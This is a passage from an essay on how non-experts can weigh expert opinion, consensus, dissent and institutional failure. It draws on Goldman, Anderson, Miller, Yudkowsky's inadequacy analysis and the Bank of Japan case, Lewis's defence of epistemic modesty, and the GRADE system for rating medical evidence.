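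A good record is better evidence than a credential, and Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that outsiders can check such a record because a claim can be beyond laypeople at one time and obvious to them later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A car owner who can't fix an engine can still see that it runs after the mechanic has finished. When there are thousands of possible answers, a correct one is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Once a few experts have proved themselves, an outsider can reasonably extend some trust to the people they train and recommend.

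But a juror can't look up a witness's track record during a trial, and advice on preventing rare events has a track record only if someone has counted the cases.

Financial interests are often easier to trace. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' analyses weren't necessarily wrong, since a company may choose to pay for analyses of its most promising drugs. But when nearly all company-sponsored analyses are favourable, another favourable result is weak evidence, while an unfavourable one would be striking.

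This comparison was possible because the sponsors differed. If everyone in a field has the same bias, an outsider can't detect it by comparing one member with another. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its results to outsiders because it competes for funds.

The experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for an outsider to use, because she usually can't judge the premises. She can still see whether people respond to each other's arguments. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils intermediate between species. A palaeontologist lists a series running from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Anderson calls this "dialogic irrationality", and a layperson can spot it without knowing anything about fossils.

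She will not notice a bad answer that has the form of a good one. If the denier had falsely replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, the reply would have passed this test. Speed and confidence are also unreliable signs of a good answer, because debaters practise them and lawyers pay for expert witnesses who have them.

Over years, however, the pattern of answers reveals more, because an outsider can see which side revises its claims. In 2003 two critics attacked a reconstruction of northern hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. According to Anderson, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors and confirmed the main result. One of the original scientists published corrected work with better data, and other scientists reached the same conclusion by different methods. Opponents ignored all this and went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper.

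These checks are better at exposing a weak or dishonest expert than at choosing between two good ones. Worsnip suspects that when genuine experts are widely split, outsiders usually can't tell who is right, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) recommends that they stop trying.

### Why independence matters

Goldman shows that counting the experts on each side can mislead, although it seems to avoid the problem of choosing between them. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

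If an expert would accept a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the claim. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the two ratios multiply to 81. If he simply copies her, he agrees with her whether the claim is true or false, so his ratio is 1 and the total stays at 9. His ratio is also 1 if he agrees with her only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. His agreement adds support only if he is more likely to agree with her when the claim is true than when it is false.

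Lackey points out that experts rarely just copy one another, since they do some checking before they pass on a colleague's result. Suppose the second expert reviews the first one's work and would endorse the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 50% of the time if it were false. His likelihood ratio is 1.9, which brings the combined ratio to about 17. That is stronger evidence than one expert's judgement, but much weaker than two independent judgements.

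For numerical estimates, such as how much a vitamin reduces a risk, there is a formula for how much is lost. Suppose n experts each make an estimate, their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two have correlation r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average of the n estimates is

(σ²/n²) × (n + n(n−1)r) = σ² × (1 + (n−1)r)/n

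The first n inside the bracket comes from the experts' separate errors, and n(n−1)r comes from the errors they share. The average of k independent experts would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

effective number of opinions = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

With 100 experts and r of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
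|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, adding more experts never raises the effective number of independent opinions above 1/r. A petition with a thousand signatures may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one with ten if the signers trained in the same places and rely on the same studies.

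Even if a hundred experts amount to only 3.3 independent ones, each of those may still be far more accurate than an outsider, so the small number doesn't make her opinion nearly as good as theirs. The formula discounts experts for shared errors, so they lose no weight for agreeing because the evidence is overwhelming. Outsiders can seldom measure r, the correlation between the experts' errors, and have to guess it from what the experts have in common, such as their training, data and funders.

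The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that Goldman's test penalises scientists for working together, although discussion and division of labour usually improve their conclusions. The formula can account for this, since discussion can make each expert more accurate as well as making their errors more alike. Suppose it raises r from 0.1 to 0.3 among 100 experts but halves each one's typical error. Halving the error divides the variance by four, so the group is now worth about 13 independent experts of the original accuracy, up from 9. If discussion had raised r without making anyone more accurate, the group would be worth only about 3.

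### What else could explain the agreement

Miller asks what best explains a consensus. The experts may agree because they know the answer, but they may also have been lucky, the evidence or a shared prejudice may have misled them all, or they may have agreed in public for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report by leading geneticists on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The report presented a consensus, but the geneticists had major disagreements about what doses were safe. According to historical research that Miller cites, they hid these disagreements because they feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and because they thought the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

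Miller thinks knowledge is probably the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold together, each of which is a matter of degree. The first is social calibration, which means that the experts use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. The 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo may have failed this condition, since one researcher argues that its consensus document left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings. The second is apparent consilience, which means that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. The case for folic acid meets this condition well, because a randomised trial and the fall in birth defects in Chile have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. The third is that the people who agree are socially diverse.

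Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, gives diversity a similar role in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She argues that no single method makes scientific claims reliable, and that they earn trust by surviving criticism from a community with varied experience. In one of her cautionary cases, from 1873, the American physician Edward Clarke popularised the theory that higher education would damage women's reproductive health. Scientists were then overwhelmingly male, and one of Clarke's best critics was a woman, the physician Mary Putnam Jacobi. A layperson might have noticed the problem by asking who was absent from the discussion, but not by counting eminent men.

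The philosopher Aviezer Tucker, whose work Miller discusses, proposes a simpler set of conditions. A consensus is good evidence of knowledge if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members share no interest, ideology or bias that would explain their agreement. The Soviet consensus on Lysenko's biology fails the first condition, because dissenters risked the labour camps. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, had already argued that even a varied group can converge on a poor theory, because different biases may happen to push people the same way. Tucker thinks this is unlikely, and arithmetic supports him up to a point. If five subgroups have five unrelated biases, and each bias has a 30% chance of leading its subgroup to the same view, the chance that all five arrive there is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But this calculation only works if the biases are unrelated. If all five subgroups depend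 on one funder, the chance could be close to 30%.

None of these writers gives a layperson a way to detect disagreement that experts are still hiding. Anderson counts reports by the National Academy of Sciences as evidence of consensus, and the 1956 radiation report would have counted. Her other two sources, surveys of individual experts and reviews of the published research, are harder for a committee to control. For climate change she has all three, including Oreskes's 2004 review of published papers, in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position, and none rejected it.

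### What a few dissenters show

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority with a few dissenters is often stronger evidence than complete agreement. People conform most readily to a unanimous group, so we would expect complete agreement if the experts had simply copied one another. A little dissent makes that explanation less likely. Such conformity occurred in the early twentieth century, when several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a kind of radiation that does not exist, after the eminent René Blondlot announced their discovery.

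Dellsén gives an example with 100 experts, of whom a layperson already knows that at least 51 accept a theory. The layperson thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all the others copy the majority. Otherwise, each of the other 49 judges separately and accepts the theory 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. On Dellsén's figures, the theory gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, it gets only about as much support as if 86 did.

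Complete agreement among experts can be weaker evidence for a theory than a large majority, because groupthink can produce complete agreement whether or not the theory is true. Suppose 49 experts are each right 90% of the time when they judge independently. Suppose also that groupthink takes over 1% of the time, and that it then produces complete agreement in favor of the theory half the time and a 44 to 5 split in favor one time in a hundred. If the theory is true, the probability of complete agreement is about 1.1%, with 0.6% from independent judgment and 0.5% from groupthink. If the theory is false, the probability is still about 0.5%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2. The 44 to 5 split has a probability of about 18% if the theory is true and 0.01% if it is false, a ratio of over 1,000.

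That ratio is so large because the experts in the example are either wholly independent or copies. Real experts are usually somewhere in between. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will sometimes split 95 to 5 in favor of a false theory without any groupthink, and the advantage of having dissenters shrinks and could disappear. Dellsén also excludes questions on which experts could hardly be wrong by now, such as whether bacteria cause tuberculosis.

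His more modest conclusion holds. In a well-known study of climate research, 97.1% of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% were uncertain. Publicising a scientist who disagrees is no reason to doubt the rest, because some dissent is normal even when the majority is right.

It may also help to ask who the dissenters are. Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025), a blog post on Tucker's work, suggests that outsiders can trust a varied majority more easily when the dissenters all come from one narrow group with an obvious bias. By the same reasoning, dissent from people with little in common deserves more attention.

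### Elite common sense and predictable opinions

Two posts on the online forum LessWrong offer broader rules for people who can't investigate every field. Beckstead, in *Common sense as a prior*, advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls the standards of such people "elite common sense". The coalition's members should be trustworthy by signs that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, because someone who relies only on her own impressions will tend to pick people who share her blind spots. People with elite common sense usually defer to physicists about physics and doctors about medicine, but only partly to economists, and even less to sociologists and philosophers.

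Beckstead's test for an unconventional idea is whether its supporter can persuade a wide range of such people, not just out-argue them. The world's cleverest creationist could probably out-argue an ordinary high-school student, but the student should barely change his mind, because he knows that someone else could out-argue the creationist.

Beckstead also gives more weight to people's conclusions than to the reasons they offer. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into children's eyes. Researchers saw that the villagers then fed the children the rest of the liver, which is rich in the vitamin A the children needed, but didn't regard that as part of the treatment. An outsider who examined only the villagers' explanation would have rejected a remedy that worked.

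The advice is less helpful where people won't consider arguments carefully, and Beckstead names religion and politics as examples. Also, few people can put their evidence before a broad coalition of successful strangers. Most will have to guess what the strangers would say, and someone who is overconfident about her idea will probably overestimate how well they would receive it. Showing the idea to real experts, as Lewis advises, is a better check.

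In *Trusting Expert Consensus*, Hallquist relies more on survey figures. He thinks an overwhelming consensus should almost always outweigh anything else a non-expert thinks she knows. A majority of 70% or more is strong evidence that can sometimes be overcome, and a bare majority gives her little evidence. He would distrust a whole field only if its members' opinions could have been predicted from facts that have nothing to do with whether those opinions are true.

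If a group would hold a view whether or not it was true, the group's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for the view. Hallquist's example is a survey in which 72.8% of philosophers were atheists, while 72.3% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists. Hallquist says most of these specialists were religious before they took up philosophy and entered the field to defend their beliefs, so their theism mainly reflects who chose to specialise.

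Hallquist applies the rule to biblical scholars too, most of whom are Christians or Jews, but still thinks non-experts should presume that Jesus existed. He estimates that at least three-quarters of the few non-religious scholars are fairly confident of it. Neil Godfrey, writing on Vridar, replied that by Hallquist's own rule their opinion should also count for little, because nearly all of them used to be believers, people dislike admitting they were wrong, and Jesus is a cultural icon even for atheists.

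Godfrey is right that former believers are not an independent check on believers, and if scholars have assumed that Jesus existed without examining the question, as he says, their agreement is weaker evidence. But his explanation also shows how easily the rule can be stretched, since anyone can find a motive for an opinion after learning what it is. If both religious belief and its loss predict the same view, it is hard to say what view would have been surprising. Hallquist warns against explaining opinions away like this after the fact. The rule works best when the outsider writes down her prediction first, then looks for experts whose background would lead her to expect the opposite. If they agree with the rest, she should take that seriously.

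### People who distrust the institutions

Worsnip's objection that Anderson's criteria mostly track status applies to publications, citations, prizes and academy memberships, which all come from the institutions a distrustful person suspects. Even people who respect credentials recognize them selectively. In an experiment Anderson describes, the psychologist Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate science authors. When an author said global warming posed a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author said the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed.

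The objection holds for rankings and prizes, but it is much weaker against the checks on conduct. A reader can notice, without trusting any university, that one side keeps repeating a claim after someone has answered it, or that few of a petition's signers work on the subject. These checks can also count against official experts. Anderson's list of warning signs includes refusing to share data without good reason, and government agencies can do that too.

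People who distrust an institution usually have some idea of what biases it, so they can look for experts whom that bias would not affect. Those who think American universities reward alarm about the climate can look at other countries. Anderson reports that 32 national science academies endorse the conclusion that humans are causing global warming, and these academies answer to different governments. Those who think drug companies inflate the benefits of medicines can look for publicly funded trials, such as the 1991 folic acid trial run by Britain's Medical Research Council. If experts unaffected by the suspected bias agree with the distrusted ones, bias is a worse explanation for their shared view.

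Someone who suspects every institution will find no outsiders he trusts. He can see for himself whether an eclipse arrives on time or an engine starts, but he can't tell whether a vitamin has prevented a few birth defects in every ten thousand pregnancies, because the people who count the cases work for the institutions he suspects.

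## The case for predicting where institutions fail

Distrust of institutions is more useful when it is selective and an outsider can state the reasons for it in advance. Yudkowsky (2017), who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, proposes a method for deciding which institutions to distrust in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. The method, which he calls inadequacy analysis, starts from the idea of an efficient market, in which prices already reflect what traders know, and identifies the features that make those prices hard to beat. Yudkowsky defers to institutions that have these features about as completely as any defender of preemption, but when an institution lacks them, he thinks an outsider need not be very humble about concluding that the people in charge have made a mistake.

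### Why stock prices are hard to beat

In an old joke, an economist sees a $20 bill on the street, and a colleague says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky thinks the colleague is wrong about a quiet street. He asked about twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill, and five had. But a bill that has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people have had the chance to take it.

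Yudkowsky treats the stock market as the place where an easy profit is least likely to go unclaimed. If a share is worth 1% more than its price, a trader who notices can profit by buying it, and the buying pushes the price up towards the right value. Thousands of people can do this without asking anyone's permission, and they soon find out whether they were right. He limits the claim to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares compared with one another. He is much less sure that shares as a whole are priced correctly compared with bonds, because professionals mostly compete to beat other stock traders. Within those limits, if he reasons that Microsoft is about to move 5%, he concludes that his reasoning is faulty.

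A doctor who knows that a health agency's recommendation is wrong can't profit when the agency corrects it, as an investor can when an underpriced stock rises. So mistakes in public advice can last even when many people know about them.

An agency with poor incentives may still be right. Yudkowsky says he would not have been surprised to find that a central bank was competent, and not very surprised to find that it was incompetent, which amounts to a weaker prior in the bank's favor. Someone who starts out 95% confident in a policy drops to 79% after a critic presents evidence that is five times likelier if the policy is wrong than if it is right, so she still sides with the institution. If she had first looked at the institution's incentives and cut her confidence to 60%, the same evidence would take her down to 23%, and she would side with the critic. Because her opinion of the incentives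 determines which side she takes, she needs to be about as careful with it as with the critic's argument.

### Three reasons a mistake can last

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of lasting failure into three groups. In the first, the people who make a decision do not benefit from getting it right. The governors of the Bank of Japan receive no bonus if the economy grows by a trillion dollars, and nobody else can set Japan's monetary policy.

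An outsider can check this by asking what happens to the decision-makers after a good decision and after a bad one, and who could act if they refused. Much of the answer is public, in pay rules, terms of appointment and the law that gives a body its powers. For example, British officials decide how much folic acid goes into flour. If they set the level too low, some babies will have spina bifida, but no parent will know that a higher level would have prevented it. If they set it too high and a patient suffers nerve damage, the patient may well blame them. That difference could make officials too cautious, which is a good reason to look closely at the upper limit they rely on. But the evidence that the limit is wrong is Wald's recalculation of the old nerve-damage figures, not the officials' incentives.

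People also work for more than pay. Central bankers care what other economists think of them, which can push them towards the truth or towards whatever their friends believe. Outsiders will find this influence much harder to check than a salary.

In the second group, someone has the information that decision-makers need, but the decision-makers can't reliably get it. A patient choosing a surgeon is in this position if only the hospital knows how many of each surgeon's patients died. Readers can check for this problem by finding out who holds the facts, whether they publish them, and whether anyone independent audits them.

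The third group is coordination traps, which economists describe as bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. Suppose two hospitals use a poor supplier, and a better one will enter the market only if both switch. If both do, each gains 5 units. If only one does, it loses 2. Neither gains by going first, so they may stay with the poor supplier indefinitely. An outsider can look for a trap like this by checking what insiders say in anonymous surveys or after they retire, and what happened to the last person who tried to change things alone. If insiders don't privately want the change, they disagree with the outsider and there is no trap.

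*Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, describes the book's longest example, which concerns hospitalized babies who have to be fed through a vein. When Yudkowsky was writing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved a product with the right mix of fats. He traces the resulting deaths and brain damage to regulators, politicians, voters, journalists and funders, none of whom could fix the problem alone. A commenter on the review thought the biggest single cause was the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval. An outsider who starts with a broad explanation of institutional failure can easily miss that kind of fact.

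Aaronson admires the book but complains that Yudkowsky never asks how often such mechanisms are needed to explain a failure. Aaronson says that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the obstacle was a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If that is typical, inadequacy analysis will miss many failures, because no one could have predicted them from the rules or incentives.

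This kind of analysis can also find too many weaknesses. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky worries about readers who will always be able to think of at least one of his causes of institutional failure and conclude that they can beat the institution. Suppose 90% of bodies that give wrong advice have at least one of these weaknesses, but so do 80% of bodies that give right advice. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and should lower 95% confidence in the advice to about 94%. If a more specific weakness turned up in 60% of the wrong cases and 10% of the right ones, finding it would lower the same confidence to 76%. Nobody has measured these rates, so the person doing the analysis has to guess them, and she will usually have started looking for weaknesses because she already disliked the advice.

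### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example began with a footnote in a paper he was writing about a possible "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in the abilities of AI. He needed an estimate of how fast a fully developed economy grows, and he didn't base it on Japan because he thought the country's central bank was creating far too little money. On this view, employers seldom cut wages, so when people spend less, firms cut jobs and output instead. New money can then put idle workers back to work. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, when Japan's slump might have come from its shrinking and ageing population, how few women worked, or heavy regulation. John had also seen him back contrarian ideas before and be badly wrong, including a theory about the causes of obesity.

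Yudkowsky had learned of the Bank's error from economists' blogs. He noticed which writers had made correct predictions and followed their reasoning as well as he could. He names one of them, the economist Scott Sumner, who writes about monetary policy. Well-known academics, including Ben Bernanke, had also criticised the Bank, and earlier Japanese governments had pressed it to create more money, without success. Many experts opposed the Bank's policy, so an outsider who agreed with them was not defying an expert consensus.

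Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank changed its policy. Shinzo Abe had included monetary policy in his campaign to become prime minister. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank began buying huge quantities of bonds with newly created money, with the stated goal of doubling the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) then grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He concluded that the economy had been running 2.3% below its capacity for lack of money.

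He admits that this was an unfair test of his judgement, because governments tend to adopt the most mainstream of the ideas he likes. A reader of the chapter gave the example of someone who makes fifty proposals, of which a government adopts ten and eight work. Despite that impressive-sounding record, thirty of the fifty could have been terrible ideas that any expert would have rejected.

The test also didn't come out as he reported. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, looked up the official data. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the 2008–09 recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over in March of that year, and no clear effect on unemployment. The 2017 article Yudkowsky cited as a more recent update gave no GDP figures, and its only chart showed the share of prime-age people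 in the labour force, where the effect looked weak to Barnett. The Bank's target was 2% inflation, but Japan had no substantial, lasting inflation until 2022. A brief jump in April 2014 almost certainly came from a rise in sales tax.

Sumner responded that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He agreed that Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions of dollars" for what was at stake seemed excessive, since in the long run extra money raises prices without changing output or employment. But he still thought the new policy had raised output for a time. Share prices had reacted as if it would, unemployment fell well below its level in the boom of 2006, and growth held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after an earlier one in the 1990s. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so underlying output growth should have been slowing, and a steady trend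 could hide an improvement. Sumner had a theory of his own to defend, but he pointed out that Paul Krugman, who holds very different views on monetary policy, also thought the change had worked to some extent. Barnett found this reasonable and agreed that a modest benefit was plausible.

Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year in 2013. If output was 2.3% below capacity, the loss was about $115 billion a year. At that rate, it would take nearly nine years to lose one trillion dollars and more than seventeen to lose two. The Bank's critics did think the problem had lasted a long time, so a loss of "trillions" isn't absurd. But it depends on a gap of that size lasting many years, which the growth of 2013 can't establish.

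Barnett's check refutes the confirmation that Yudkowsky claimed, because the falling trend that Kuroda was supposed to have reversed did not exist. It leaves open whether the old policy was too tight. The Bank kept missing its inflation target, so Japan may never have had as much monetary expansion as the critics wanted, much as a trial of folic acid at 0.4 milligrams would not settle what 4 milligrams can do. But Barnett argues that if the old policy had been wasting trillions, even a half-measure should have had a noticeable effect. The lack of one is decent evidence against the large version of Yudkowsky's claim. It is very weak evidence against Sumner's modest one, since an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would be hard to see amid ordinary fluctuations.

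Yudkowsky's method does little to prevent the kind of mistake he made. He had a plausible account of the Bank's incentives, and he had picked an economist whose general view Barnett also finds convincing. But he then saw a growth figure that fit his view and got the earlier trend wrong, although anyone could have looked it up. Another outsider did look it up, using a few public charts and no theory of institutions.

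### "How are you better?"

Lewis argues for deferring to experts because groups of well-informed people tend to be accurate, though he accepts that they sometimes fail badly. His reply in *In defence of epistemic modesty* to people who explain away expert opinion is "How are you better?" A good explanation of why experts might be wrong isn't by itself a reason to think that the person offering it would do better.

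Lewis describes several ways in which the explanation can fall short. If economists have a poor record of prediction, they lose one advantage over an amateur with no record, but they still know far more about the economy. The fault may apply equally to the critic, since if political ideology distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too. A fault that affects only the experts may not outweigh their other advantages. Even if it does, a different group may still be better placed than the critic. Someone who shows that academic philosophers can't be trusted about consciousness still has to account for the thoughtful people outside universities who have studied the question and disagree with her.

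Lewis uses drug companies as an example of a biased source that still leans towards the truth. A company wants evidence that its drug works, and that evidence is easier to get if the drug does work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies report success for 95% of drugs that work and 60% of drugs that don't. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is weak evidence that the drug works. The report would be evidence against the drug only if companies reported success more often for drugs that don't work than for drugs that do. So finding a bias is usually a reason to be less confident in a source's claim, but seldom a reason to believe the opposite.

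This is a strong reply to someone who concludes that a committee is wrong just because it has bad incentives. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument about Japan. He lowered his confidence in the Bank of Japan because of its incentives, then relied on other economists to identify its mistake.

Lewis also distinguishes cases where experts are surprisingly wrong from cases where experts are surprisingly scarce. Public health specialists generally know a lot about smoking but much less about nicotine by itself, so an outsider might catch up with most of them on nicotine fairly quickly. But Lewis thinks a few scattered people will know the subject well, and catching up with them could take a lot of work.

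Yudkowsky's other main anecdote is about a gap like this. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes with dark winters. Spending an hour a day in front of a small lightbox had not helped, but a winter trip to Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light and hung 130 bright LED bulbs in their home for about $600. He could find no published study of the idea, but he decided not to take that as a sign of a hidden flaw. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter, and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

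One patient with no comparison group is poor evidence that the lights work, and Yudkowsky himself says he would be moderately surprised if they worked reliably. But it was reasonable to try them. The experiment was cheap, the illness was serious, the usual treatment had already failed, and the couple could see whether she felt better. To justify trying them, he needed only a modest chance of success and didn't have to think that any doctor was mistaken.

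Dosing may be a common gap of this kind. Another reader of Yudkowsky's chapter quotes FDA researchers who found, in the medical journal *JAMA*, that failure to settle on the right dose was a major reason the agency rejected drugs. Companies often fix the dose early and seldom formally compare doses in their large final trials. A patient who asks whether anyone has tested a higher or lower dose may be asking a question her doctor can't answer, and if the drug is dangerous, she can't safely experiment to find out.

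### Choosing between experts

Yudkowsky answers Lewis's question by saying that he seldom has to be better than the experts as a group. He claims, as quoted by a reader of Aaronson's review, that finding the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution to a reasonably healthy field. On Japan, he only had to decide whether Sumner and the Bank of Japan's other critics were more credible than the Bank.

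Huemer and Worsnip both doubt that outsiders can tell which side to believe when genuine experts are split. Inadequacy analysis may offer a way around this problem. If one side has a motive to hold its position whether or not it is true, and the other doesn't, outsiders have a reason to lean towards the side without the motive, even if they can't follow the technical argument. This works best when the motive is specific and the two sides don't share it. For example, a central bank has a motive to defend its own past decisions that university economists lack. It works badly when both sides are professors at similar universities, as in most disputes about macroeconomic theory.

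Sumner himself would not go as far as his admirer. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy rather than his own, because he sees "no objective reason" to favour his view over Krugman's.

Yudkowsky also answers a common form of the modest argument, which holds that he has no more right to his confidence than a crank, who also thinks he reasons unusually well. He replies that a person should consider everything she knows about herself, not just what she shares with cranks. Otherwise she could never be sure she was awake, since people who are dreaming usually think they are awake too. If a third of all the moments in which people think so occur in dreams, she would have to give herself a one-in-three chance of being asleep. She is justified in being far more confident than that, because waking life is full of detail that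 dreams lack.

He is right that belonging to a group with many unreliable members doesn't settle how reliable someone is. But comparing the amateur economist to someone who is awake gives her too much credit. A person who is awake has an enormous amount of evidence of it at every moment, while someone who has read a few good blogs has only a little evidence to distinguish her from someone who has read a few bad ones, and most of it is her own impression that the blogs are good.

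Defenders of the two positions have since moved closer on some points. In a public discussion, Lewis and Habryka (2018) agreed that the hard part is deciding who the experts are. Lewis conceded that people can choose experts who give the answer they want. He also said he would follow forecasters with a good record over more prestigious intelligence analysts. Habryka accepted much of Lewis's theory but expected people who apply it naively to end up copying one another, as investors do in a panic.

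In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the modest position's claim that other people's opinions are evidence. He rejects a bolder claim that he thinks people use it to defend, that nobody can reasonably depart far from expert opinion without information the experts lack. He thinks someone who has worked to understand both a question and the reasons for the experts' opinions should substitute her own judgement for theirs, even if they know more. But he also describes modesty as a method for when people can't spare that much attention, "which is most of the time". For most people and most advice, that is nearly the same as Lewis's recommendation.

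Mowshowitz goes further than Yudkowsky and thinks a careful person can beat even the stock market. His example is the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund, Situational Awareness, grew to $45 billion and then shrank to $10 billion after its lenders demanded their money back and forced it to sell. Mowshowitz blames too much borrowing and says Aschenbrenner was basically right to trust his own analysis. A more modest reader could reply that trusting their own analysis is what leads people to borrow too much, and one fund's record isn't enough to show who is right.

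Lewis has reduced the remaining disagreement to two claims that Yudkowsky needs. The first is that institutions fail often and badly enough for a sensible outsider to do better in a fair number of cases, and the second is that outsiders can tell which cases those are. Yudkowsky's account of incentives gives good reason to believe that failures can last, but much less reason to think that outsiders can identify them. His two main examples are an economic recovery that the data do not clearly show and a single patient who felt better. To support the second claim, people would have to write down which institutions they think are failing, and why, before anyone knows the outcome, and then count how often they were right.

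## The case for trusting advice only as far as its evidence goes

Yudkowsky distrusted the Bank of Japan partly because of what its governors stood to gain. Many people in evidence-based medicine would disregard the governors and trust the policy only as far as the studies behind it support it. This approach spares an outsider from judging anyone's motives or credentials, but she has to judge the research herself or find someone who has.

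Evidence-based medicine spread in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, it displaced an older approach in which doctors relied on accumulated wisdom and unsystematic observation. It favours randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Without randomisation, researchers have to worry about confounders, which are factors that differ between the groups and also affect the outcome, such as wealth in the early study of multivitamins and birth defects.

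### How GRADE rates evidence

Few people can evaluate a large set of trials, so many panels publish a rating of the evidence along with their advice. One widely used rating system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization adopted in 2007.

GRADE has four levels of certainty, and reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure can have a higher rating than the evidence that it prevents deaths. In the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain, high certainty means strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and moderate certainty means that it is probably similar. Low certainty means that the true effect may be substantially larger or smaller than the estimate, and very low certainty means that it probably is.

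The rating depends first on study design. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high and observational studies at low, because statistical adjustment seldom removes every difference between people who chose a treatment and people who didn't. Reviewers then look for five problems, any of which can lower the rating.

Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran a study, such as letting doctors foresee which treatment the next patient would get, or losing track of many patients. Reviewers ask how much the faulty studies affect the overall result. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, six weaker trials with 359 patients suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while three sounder trials with 1,288 patients suggested only 1 day. The reviewers used only the sounder trials and didn't lower the rating. When weak and sound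 trials agree, reviewers can use them all, since a faulty study's result may still be right. They usually lower the rating when faulty studies supply most of the data.

The direction of a bias matters too. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors who knew which patients were taking it would have been quicker to blame it for a patient's symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so this bias made the finding more convincing.

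Evidence can have four other problems. It is inconsistent if trials of the same treatment get clearly different results and nobody can explain why. It is indirect if the patients, doses or outcomes in the studies differ in important ways from those the advice concerns. It is imprecise if the range of plausible effects runs from a worthwhile benefit to none. Reviewers may also suspect publication bias, which arises when disappointing results stay unpublished. They usually can't see the missing studies, so they look for signs such as several small trials funded by companies. In a review of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, all 11 trials had industry sponsors, and the largest had 234 participants.

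The method rates the evidence from the 1991 folic acid trial differently for different women. The rating starts at high. For a woman who has already had an affected pregnancy and takes 4 milligrams a day, a reviewer might lower it one level for imprecision, since the researchers recorded only 27 defects. For a woman with no such history who takes 0.4 milligrams, the reviewer could well lower it again for indirectness.

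Guyatt and colleagues also suggest considering a higher rating for observational evidence, by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles a risk or cuts it by at least half, and by two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating from low to moderate.

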